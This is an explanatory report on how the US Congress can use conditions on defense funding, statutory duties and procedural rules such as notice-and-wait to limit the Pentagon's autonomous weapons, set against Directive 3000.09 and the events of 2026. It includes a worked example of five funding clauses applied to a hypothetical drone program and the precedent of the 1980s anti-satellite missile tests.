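# Conditions on US Defense Funding as a Control on Autonomous Weapons

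## Who controls Pentagon money and who sets the rules for autonomous weapons

Congress decides how much money the US armed forces receive. The Department of Defense writes most of the detailed rules on how it builds and uses weapons, including weapons that choose their own targets. Congress can use its control of funding to influence those rules. It can pass a law that withholds money for a weapon until the department has done something, or that bans spending on a particular purpose. Congress has put such conditions on other weapons for decades. On autonomous weapons, it has so far mostly asked the department to report what it is doing, through clauses in the defense policy laws for fiscal years 2024 to 2026.

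The main American rule on autonomous weapons is therefore a policy document and not a law. The department first issued it, as Directive 3000.09, in 2012, and the version in public view is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It bans no weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, makes a point of this because a number of news reports have claimed the opposite. (Under an executive order of September 2025 the department also calls itself the Department of War, and its head, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War.)

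### From a budget request to a signed contract

Under the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution (Article I, Section 9), money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A president can request money and veto a spending bill but cannot lawfully fund a program with money Congress has not provided. Article I also gives Congress the power to raise armies and make rules for them, and it limits army appropriations to two years. In practice, the Pentagon requests money every year.

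The budget process starts with the president's request, normally due in February, for the fiscal year that begins on October 1. The Armed Services committees of the House and Senate then draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). An authorization act creates or continues programs and sets policy and funding ceilings for them, but normally provides no money. Meanwhile, the Appropriations committees draft the defense appropriations act, which lets the department commit and spend money from the Treasury. Once both are law, the White House budget office releases the funds in portions, the department signs contracts and the Treasury pays the bills. Research money is usually available for new commitments for two years and procurement money for three, so a clause in one year's act can still govern contracts that officials sign after that year ends.

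The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) shows how much the figures at these stages can differ. Its job is to develop, test and field large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly. At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst put its budget at $225 million for fiscal year 2026 and the request for 2027 at $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The 2027 figure, still only a request at the time, was more than 240 times the 2026 budget.

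The authorization came next. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the FY2027 NDAA on June 5 and the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. The act was still unsettled in late November. Even a finished NDAA would give DAWG only a spending ceiling and instructions, not the money itself.

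The money requires an appropriation, and in early December the outlook for one was poor. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* appeared alongside reports that President Trump was insisting on his full $1.5 trillion defense request, while reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority, seemed to have reached a dead end. The White House was already listing the exceptions it wanted in the next continuing resolution, the stopgap law that funds agencies when full-year bills are late. A stopgap usually holds each program to the previous year's rate. Unless Congress wrote in an exception, DAWG would be held to about $225 million a year, possibly for months, despite its much larger request. The most prominent exceptions were for munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile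 defense.

Once money arrives, officials inside the Pentagon have wide say over where it goes. On September 30 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which makes one small office, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, the center for autonomy strategy and for recommending shifts in investment. The military departments keep most of the acquisition funds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The project is also meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Congress has more control over what the command can buy than over whether it exists. The president can create a command under existing law and inform Congress within 60 days, but the budget and acquisition powers that planners want for it may need new legislation.

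### Which weapons count as autonomous

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition depends on who picks the target, not on how advanced the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a weapon that chooses its own targets from all tanks of a given model is autonomous. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, provided a person decides what to hit.

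Public debate mostly classifies weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, categories that the Congressional Research Service matches to the directive's terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, choose the target and release the weapon from a ground station. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as its example of semi-autonomous systems. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships works this way in its automatic mode, detecting, tracking and firing at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could give the order. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1990s, circles until it picks up a radar signal of the kind it was programmed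 for, then dives at the source.

The two vocabularies do not match exactly. A Phalanx in automatic mode has a human on the loop but is still an autonomous weapon under the directive. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person does not always approve each engagement, because one decision to attack a tank formation may cover several separate hits. The directive also counts some missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous. Their operators rely on tactics and timing to make it likely that only the intended targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

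A Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, shows how hard it is to tell an autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation which found that operators had steered a drone toward a gas station, after which software on board selected a specific object, probably the propane tanks. Three civilians died, and investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer from the wreckage. If the operators had chosen the station as their target, the software only picked the aim point, and the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon could cover the drone. If they had sent it to the area to find something worth hitting, it was autonomous. The hardware would be the same in both cases. Any funding condition that depends on the word "autonomous" faces the same difficulty.

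### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through use in combat. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes AI that is not part of a weapon, such as software that proposes target lists to planners. The House committee wants the Department of Defense to close this gap, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

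Every covered weapon must be designed to let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This general standard comes with more concrete requirements. Testers must check hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.

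Most weapons then go through the ordinary acquisition process, but autonomous weapons also need a senior review unless they are exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt unless they have a mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or if they defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels. Both of these exemptions cover only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people. The last exemption is for autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel. Phalanx is therefore exempt when it shoots down missiles, but a Harpy-like weapon, or any weapon that selects people as targets, needs the senior review.

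Officials who claim that a weapon is exempt from the review must document the claim before formal development and again before fielding. A working group from several Pentagon offices will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a military service or agency asks. The organization that wants the weapon therefore makes the first judgment about whether it needs the review.

A weapon that does need the review must pass it twice, with a slightly different set of officials each time.

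| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need | Demonstrations cover the actual interfaces, doctrine and training |
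| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

For a large program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the Pentagon's decision point for starting full engineering work. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Research and early prototypes come before either point, so the department can spend a lot of money on a design before any of these officials has to approve it. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including as a prototype that troops take to war. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or likely enemy countermeasures later differ substantially from what the officials approved.

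In a case of "urgent military need", any of the four officials in the table may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers. A waiver lifts the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but the human-judgment standard and the general testing rules stay in force. Since the FY2026 NDAA, the department has had to tell Congress when it grants a waiver.

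### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's human-judgment standard does not require a person to approve every shot, although people often read it that way. The directive includes a two-stage procedure for approving weapons that engage targets without further human input, which it would not need if it banned them. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive.

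The standard requires human involvement in the decision to use the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) interprets this to mean that a person must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. How much judgment is "appropriate" varies. A 2018 US government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service called the word "a flexible term" whose content can change with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single system. A decision to switch on the weapon may be enough for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles over open sea, but may not be for a weapon that hunts vehicles in a city. The directive leaves reviewing officials to decide how much judgment is enough.

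A defense official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it, and practice may be about to change. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that future war may call for completely autonomous ones. The passage is in a chapter on the future, so it does not change any weapon today. But a shift from human approval to human monitoring would not require amending the directive's central standard.

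### Why a directive protects less than a statute

Statutes and directives both bind the Department of Defense, but the department can change its own directives without a vote in Congress. Changing a statute takes votes in both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each to override a veto. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) records that officials amended it in 2017 only to update titles and references. They issued the present version on January 25, 2023, when the original's ten-year term ran out.

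The 2023 rewrite of the directive was mild. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled it, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". It was meant partly to clear up a misunderstanding within the department, where some leaders had seen the senior review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomy, Lawfare reported. This is some evidence that a directive can restrain people beyond what its text requires. That extra restraint can also be lost easily, since the department weakened the cautious reading just by publishing a clearer version.

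Internal guidance also depends on the department having the staff and the will to apply it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey that asked officials on ten Pentagon AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The evidence is limited because the department has more than 300 such projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and a memo carries less weight than a directive. However, the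 directive requires weapon developers to follow the department's responsible AI strategy, so the staff shortage weakens that part of the directive too.

One argument for leaving the rules with the department is that it can update them quickly. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said at Ernst's hearing that policy on autonomy should change more often than it has, to keep up with threats and technology. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) generally favors more oversight by Congress, but concedes that technical standards in a statute can go out of date quickly and then be hard to change. This argument is good for test methods and performance thresholds, but weaker for whether a person must decide to use force, because that question does not go out of date with each new model. The department can also loosen its rules as quickly as it can improve them,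 and in 2026 this became a real possibility.

### The events of 2026

On January 9 the department issued three memoranda setting out an "AI-first" agenda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes for contractors. Basumallik and colleagues quote the AI strategy memo as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Liang reports that Hegseth also required companies selling AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use" of them. Vendors could then no longer forbid by contract what the law allows, and no statute prohibits autonomous weapons. Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "any non-statutory requirement" that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.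 Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory requirement, so on its face the board's power could extend to it, though not to the same words in an act of Congress.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, soon resisted the "any lawful use" policy. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to press accounts collected by the Congressional Research Service, the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked about that use, and officials began to worry that the company might try to block others. The officials asked for access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic offered to adapt its terms but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to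 national defense but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them.

On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defense contractors from working with it, and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. A federal district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for a stay. According to the Congressional Research Service, that denial undid the injunction.

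Michael defended the department's position at the May hearing, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses the department wanted to advance, including battlefield management and directing interceptions, and that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all accepted the lawful-use language. The government was divided, however. The Cipher Brief relayed news reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had overruled the risk designation for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency, and that the new contract dropped the phrase "any lawful use".

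The dispute was about contract terms, and nobody has shown a breach of Directive 3000.09. As of April, the department was not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. But for a few weeks, the most specific American limit on using such models in fully autonomous weapons was a clause in one supplier's terms of service. Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models that could have settled the dispute.

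At the same hearing, Ernst, a Republican, said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", and asked whether anyone had reviewed the rules in light of DAWG's growth. Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing lessons from the war in Iran and plans for space-based interceptors that would have to act within the first 90 seconds of a missile's flight.

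On June 5 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) gives the Secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and calls for annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", in line with a general policy of faster adoption. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the memorandum as acknowledging a need for oversight of autonomous weapons. The memorandum does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but the words "human judgment" appear nowhere in it. The department may keep the human judgment standard, but the memorandum does not require it to. Another one-sentence clause rescinds National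 Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, which shows how easily a president can undo a predecessor's executive policy.

Outside experts disagreed about how much of the directive needed rewriting. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. In Congress, the Senate committee's version of the NDAA would write the human-judgment standard into law, while the House committee's version would leave revising the directive to the Pentagon.

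The 90 days ran out around September 3. As of December 2, 2026, neither a new directive nor any account of what it might contain had become public. The directive may be late, or it may exist but not be public, as was true of the revised targeting doctrine for about two months before Bloomberg described it. Under the FY2024 NDAA, the department must tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it has no duty to tell anyone else, so members of Congress could know the new rule well before the public does.

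## The forms a funding condition can take

Members of Congress who want a firmer limit on autonomous weapons than the Defense Department's own directive have to put one into law. One way is to attach a condition to the department's funding. The seven common forms of condition are listed below, roughly from strongest to weakest. The order is rough because a condition's strength also depends on how much money it covers. For example, a certification on which all of a program's money depends restrains the department more than a hold on 5 percent of that money.

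### From a funding ban to a statement of policy

A funding ban forbids spending money on a stated purpose. The *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, as passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a typical example. It begins "none of the funds appropriated or otherwise made available by this Act" and forbids both planning and carrying out the abolition of certain budget liaison offices. A ban on an autonomous weapon would also have to name the stages it covers, such as development, testing or fielding, because it would leave everything else lawful. According to Peace Magazine, when Congress banned tests of an anti-satellite missile against objects in space in December 1985, the Pentagon responded with a plan to aim the missile at the heat of a star. A ban makes sense when Congress can describe exactly what it wants to stop and does not want any official's report or assurance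 to make the money available again.

Congress can cut a budget line by providing a smaller sum or capping an activity, as the House bill does by allowing "not more than $2,981,000" for a fund that senior commanders draw on. A cut to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would take effect even if no one had settled which of its drones are autonomous. But the department would choose what to give up, and it might keep the most autonomous drone and drop some of the testing. It might also find money for the program elsewhere in its budget. A cut therefore suits an objection to a program's size or speed better than an objection to one of its features. Some changes in the House bill cancel out, such as a $2 million reduction in the Army's operating account followed by a $2 million increase. Members use such pairs to put a purpose on the record, but the pairs contain no instructions to the department.

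A funding hold keeps back part of a sum until a specified event occurs. A typical clause lets the department obligate (commit, usually by signing a contract) no more than 75 percent of a program's funds until the Secretary of Defense delivers a named report. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, lists a variant in the Senate's bill, which would limit travel money until the Secretary reports on how the department buys software. The department can still choose not to write the report and do without the withheld money, and in the meantime it can spend the rest as it likes. Unless the clause specifies what the report must contain, even a thin one releases the money. Holds are most useful when Congress supports a program but expects the department to put off an important step, such as testing.

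A certification requires an official to vouch for a fact before money or permission is granted. For an autonomous weapon, the clause might block fielding "until the Secretary certifies that the system has passed tests under realistic conditions". Another clause on Field's list would limit the Army secretary's travel until the Army certifies that the officials who run its acquisition portfolios are qualified. A certification is more restrictive when the law defines the fact precisely. The House bill lets the department make payments for confidential military purposes on a Secretary's "certificate of necessity" but sets no test of necessity, so the official's word is enough. A drafter would choose this form when someone can check the fact and Congress wants a named person to answer for it.

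A notice-and-wait condition bars an action until a set period, such as 30 days, has passed since the department told named committees about it. The department needs nobody's consent and may go ahead when the period ends. Members can use the time to question officials or try to pass a law that stops the action. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) sets out the details a drafter has to settle, including whether the period runs in calendar days or only on days when Congress is in session, whether the day of the notice counts, and whether the department may take interim steps. Using calendar days can make the wait ineffective, since 30 days starting in early August may pass while most members are away. The form suits actions that Congress cannot foresee when it writes the law, such as the first deployment of a weapon that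 does not exist yet.

A reporting requirement obliges the department to tell Congress something but leaves it free to act. The clause should identify who writes the report, who receives it, when it is due and what it must cover. A duty to notify committees after an action is also a reporting requirement. Under the FY2024 NDAA's 30-day notification rule for changes to Directive 3000.09, for example, members may learn of a change only once it has taken effect. Reports are a sensible choice when members do not yet know enough to write a limit. But reporting requirements accumulate, and Congress removes some from time to time. The House version of the FY2027 NDAA would eliminate about 40, according to Field.

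The weakest form is a statement of policy, which usually begins "It is the policy of the United States that". It states an aim and normally creates no duty, although officials and courts may use it to interpret an unclear provision elsewhere in the same law. Sponsors tend to use one when they lack the votes for anything stronger or want to record a principle that a later law can build on.

### Duties that do not mention money

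Congress can also regulate the department directly, in a provision that starts "The Secretary of Defense shall" or "The Secretary may not" and doesn't mention funds. The Senate committee's proposal to write the human-judgment standard into law would impose a direct duty. A requirement to give notice or submit a report is also a direct duty, unless some of the money depends on it, which makes it a funding condition.

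A direct duty applies whichever account pays for the weapon, and courts treat it separately from funding decisions. *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021) describes several Supreme Court cases that show this. In the oldest, from 1886, a law fixed a diplomat's salary at $7,500 but Congress appropriated only $5,000. The Court held that the smaller sum did not change the salary fixed by law. In 2020 it ruled the same way on payments that a law had promised to health insurers. The government still owed the money, even though appropriations acts passed after that law had barred the use of their funds for the payments.

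Congress kept funding a dam in Tennessee that threatened an endangered species, but in 1978 the Supreme Court held that the funding did not exempt the dam from the Endangered Species Act. By the same reasoning, a law requiring human judgment would still apply to a drone that violated it, even if Congress later funded the drone, unless Congress clearly changed the requirement. A funding ban, by contrast, stops the covered money from paying for an activity but does not make the activity itself unlawful, so the department could continue it with money the ban does not cover.

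House and Senate rules discourage members from putting policy into appropriations bills, and a single member can object to an amendment that expands an agency's authority. A clause that only withholds funds from an activity is easier to pass. Clauses that impose direct duties therefore usually go into the NDAA, while limits on funds can go into either the NDAA or an appropriations act.

A direct duty is better for a standing rule that should cover every program, while a funding condition is better for a particular program in a particular year, especially when Congress wants the department to need something from Congress. The consequences for officials who disobey also differ, because they can be personally penalized for spending money that Congress has withheld.

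### Which words bind

A statute can contain provisions that are not legally binding. The usual example is a "sense of Congress" clause, which both chambers pass and the president signs but which only records an opinion. Drafters use "shall" to create a duty, as in "the Secretary shall", and "should" to express an opinion, as in "it is the sense of Congress that the Secretary should".

Mandatory language outside a statute is not binding either. The Appropriations committees publish long reports and explanatory statements with their bills, and these contain many instructions to the department. Congress does not vote on these documents and the president does not sign them, so by themselves they have no legal force. Stiff gives the example of a 2013 act that provided $500,000 for a review of how the FBI had carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The explanatory statement included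 an instruction for the FBI to send the Appropriations committees a report on the review. When private plaintiffs sued over what the report had left out, a federal court found that the FBI had no legal duty to produce one, because the act itself did not mention a report.

The current defense papers show the same division. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill dated November 15, sets aside $42,156,000 of the Army National Guard's personnel money for a program of partnerships with foreign forces. The department must follow that clause if Congress enacts it. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones, munitions and other priorities depends on steady annual increases. That argument would not be binding even if the bill became law unchanged.

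Congress can give committee text legal force by referring to it in the statute, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. An act might provide that the department shall spend certain funds in the amounts shown in a table in the explanatory statement. The reference must be clear, and the table must exist when the act becomes law. GAO accepted the technique in 2008, and the defense appropriations act for 2021 used it for a classified annex. Incorporation matters most for cuts to a budget line, because appropriations acts often provide large lump sums and leave the figures for individual programs to committee tables. A cut that appears only in a table may be a strong request without legal force.

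Departments usually honor requests in committee reports, because the same committees write the next year's bill. But a department that strongly disagrees with a request can legally ignore it.

Two binding texts can also conflict. GAO prefers a reading that gives effect to both, according to *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of its 2016 manual on appropriations law. In 1978 an authorization act set aside $2 million for investigating and prosecuting suspected Nazi war criminals, after Congress had already enacted a lump-sum appropriation that did not mention these cases. GAO concluded that the $2 million was still reserved for them. A specific instruction in an NDAA can likewise govern a lump sum in an appropriations act.

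When two laws can't be read consistently, the later one takes precedence. For fiscal year 1992, the defense appropriations act required the Pentagon to extend a health care contract for a year, while the authorization act allowed it to award a new one. The authorization act prevailed because the president signed it nine days after the appropriations act, even though Congress had finished it a day before the appropriations act.

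### How long a condition lasts

Courts presume that a clause in an annual appropriations act lasts only for that fiscal year unless the text clearly says otherwise. A condition on "funds made available by this Act" applies for as long as the department can commit that act's money, but it does not apply to funds left over from earlier years or to the next year's appropriation. It also would not cover money in a separate reconciliation law. The Pentagon has requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance program through such a law, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

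The phrase "this or any other Act" makes a condition broader but not permanent. Congress used it in its ban on anti-satellite tests, and GAO ruled in 1986 that it extended the ban to all other money available in fiscal year 1986 and no further. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported* noted that the ban ran through September 30, which was the last day of the fiscal year.

The word "hereafter" is the most common signal that a condition in an appropriations act is permanent. Courts have also accepted "fiscal year 2009 and thereafter". But one court refused to treat "hereinafter" as a synonym for "hereafter", because it refers only to what follows in the same document. Another held that even "hereafter", in a clause on housing funds, did not apply to money from later years. A provision's subject can also matter. A federal appeals court treated a statement of policy on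 state hunting and fishing rules as permanent, even though it was in an appropriations act, because it had nothing to do with spending.

An NDAA can contain clauses that end at different times. A direct duty with no end date stays in force until Congress repeals it, but a limit on the funds the act authorizes for one fiscal year covers only that year's funds, even though the act remains law.

An annual condition is easier to adjust as the technology changes, but it lapses if negotiators leave it out of one year's bill. Repeating it every year does not make it permanent, because courts tend to see the repetition as evidence that Congress meant each version to last a year. Opponents of a permanent condition have to pass a new law to remove it.

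A sunset clause ends an authority on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. For example, Congress could permit the department to field a class of autonomous weapons for three years, and the department would have to persuade Congress to renew that permission. The Congressional Research Service notes that sunset clauses also limit the use of old authorities for technology that Congress had not imagined. However, Congress has to find time for the renewal even when nobody objects to it.

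### Why a committee cannot hold a veto

A clause that lets the department field an autonomous weapon only if the Armed Services committees approve would be a legislative veto, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in INS v. Chadha (1983). Legislative vetoes let one chamber, both chambers or a single committee overrule an executive decision without passing a new law. Congress wrote hundreds of laws that contained them.

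Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel the suspension. The House did so without debate or a recorded vote. It did not send its resolution to the Senate or the president, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *INS v. Chadha*.

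The Court reasoned that the House had made law because its vote changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress. Chadha could have stayed without the vote. The Constitution allows Congress to make law only by passing a bill in both chambers and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a decision against a veto that required a vote of both chambers, because that also bypassed the president. A committee veto bypasses both the president and most of Congress. Justice Byron White objected in his dissent that Congress now had to either try to write laws detailed enough for every circumstance or hand the decisions to the executive.

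Congress still writes committee vetoes. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey that counted nearly 1,000 new legislative vetoes between the ruling and the end of 2013, and an appropriations law for fiscal year 2026 contains another. Agencies often comply, especially when they want to move money within an account. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions*, agencies seek approval from committees or subcommittees before certain shifts of funds, although a court would not require them to.

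For autonomous weapons, an unenforceable committee veto could be worse than none, because courts usually strike out the veto and leave the rest of the law standing. If Congress permitted the Defense Department to field a weapon only with a committee's agreement, the department could end up free to field it without that agreement. A drafter who insists on a committee veto can add a clause that cancels the permission if a court strikes out the veto.

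The safest alternative is notice with a fixed waiting period, which the Supreme Court mentioned with approval in Chadha. Letting a committee lengthen the period, for example from 30 days to 90 whenever its chair objects, would be risky, because a federal appeals court has struck down an arrangement that let a board controlled by Congress delay an airport authority's plans. The Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress may go in extending a wait.

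Congress can add a fast-track procedure for a joint resolution of disapproval, with limits on debate and amendments so that the resolution reaches a vote. A joint resolution satisfies Chadha because it must pass both chambers and go to the president. But a president who supports the weapon will veto the resolution, so it needs enough votes to override the veto.

If the law requires a joint resolution of approval, the department cannot act until Congress passes one. Either chamber can then stop a weapon by doing nothing. That gives Congress much more control, but a crowded calendar could also block a weapon that most members support. Some commentators argue that requiring approval for an action the law already allows amounts to a one-chamber veto. A drafter can reduce the risk of that objection by withholding the authority or money from the start, so that approval gives the department something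 it never had.

### A $1 billion drone program under five clauses

Suppose Congress provides $1 billion for an invented autonomous drone, in an act that takes effect on October 1, 2027. The money is available for two years and the program office plans to commit $100 million a month. The Secretary delivers a test report on March 1, 2028. On June 1 the Secretary certifies that the drone has passed realistic tests and, the same day, notifies the committees of a plan to field it. The act contains only one of these clauses:

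- **Ban:** "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to field the drone."
- **Cut:** "For the drone program, $700,000,000."
- **Hold:** "Not more than 75 percent of the funds for the drone program may be obligated until the Secretary submits the test report."
- **Certification:** "None of the funds for the drone program may be used to field the drone until the Secretary certifies that it has passed realistic tests."
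- **Notice and wait:** "None of the funds for the drone program may be used to field the drone until the date that is 30 days after the Secretary notifies the congressional defense committees."

The table shows the most the department is allowed to commit in total by each date, and whether it may spend any of that money on fielding.

| Clause | October 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 | June 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 |
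|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $1 billion, no fielding | $1 billion, no fielding | $1 billion, no fielding | $1 billion, no fielding |
| Cut | $700 million, fielding allowed | $700 million, fielding allowed | $700 million, fielding allowed | $700 million, fielding allowed |
| Hold | $750 million, fielding allowed | $1 billion, fielding allowed | $1 billion, fielding allowed | $1 billion, fielding allowed |
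| Certification | $1 billion, no fielding | $1 billion, no fielding | $1 billion, fielding allowed | $1 billion, fielding allowed |
| Notice and wait | $1 billion, no fielding | $1 billion, no fielding | $1 billion, no fielding | $1 billion, fielding allowed |

The ban is the only clause that blocks fielding on all four dates, but it leaves the whole $1 billion available for other work. The department could finish the software, buy the drones and store them, then field them with the next year's money if Congress did not renew the ban. The cut permanently takes $300 million from the program but allows fielding from the first day, with or without tests.

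The 25 percent hold has no effect on this schedule because the program, at $100 million a month, would not reach the $750 million limit until mid-May, ten weeks after the report arrives. If the report slipped to August, new contracts would stop for about three months. At $50 million a month, the program would commit only $600 million by the end of the fiscal year and would not reach the limit even without a report. A drafter can therefore judge the effect of a percentage only by comparing it with the program's spending plan.

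Under the certification and notice clauses, the date of fielding depends on when the Secretary chooses to act. A Secretary who certified on October 1 could start fielding that day, five months before the test report. A Secretary who gave notice on October 1 could start on October 31. To tie fielding to the tests, the drafter could require the Secretary to submit the test report, certify the results and then wait 30 days. With the same dates, fielding could begin on July 1. If the drafter also held back 25 percent of the money until then, the department could commit no more than $750 million before that date, and the program would run out of money for new contracts in mid-May.

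## What earlier conditions on weapons achieved

Congress has used most of these clauses before, usually over a president's objections. It has put conditions on an anti-satellite missile, the MX nuclear missile, nuclear tests, research on small nuclear warheads, and transfers of cluster munitions. It often got much of what it wanted. But other factors, such as budget deficits, Soviet decisions and doubts inside the military, usually made the same outcomes more likely, so it is hard to say how much the conditions achieved by themselves.

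### Anti-satellite tests, 1984 to 1988

In the early 1980s the Air Force was developing a missile that an F-15 fighter would launch at satellites in low orbit. President Reagan wanted it to deter Soviet attacks on American satellites and to threaten the Soviet satellites that tracked American ships. Opponents in Congress argued that the United States relied on satellites more than the Soviet Union did, so it would lose more if both sides could shoot them down. Congress still gave the program all the money Reagan requested through fiscal year 1985, according to Hunter's history of anti-satellite policy, published by Air University.

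Congress began with a 1984 compromise that barred tests against objects in space until March 1, 1985, and then allowed up to three (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Before a test, the president had to certify that the United States was negotiating in good faith for limits on such weapons, that testing was necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable harm" to national security, that the tests would not irreversibly damage the negotiations, and that they would not violate the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. The president then had to wait 15 days before testing (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

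All four points were matters of judgment. Reagan certified them on August 20, according to a White House (1985) announcement. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Air Force had scheduled its test for September 4 but postponed it when lawyers determined that the waiting period ran until midnight that day. The condition delayed the test but did not prevent it, and on September 13 the missile destroyed an old American research satellite.

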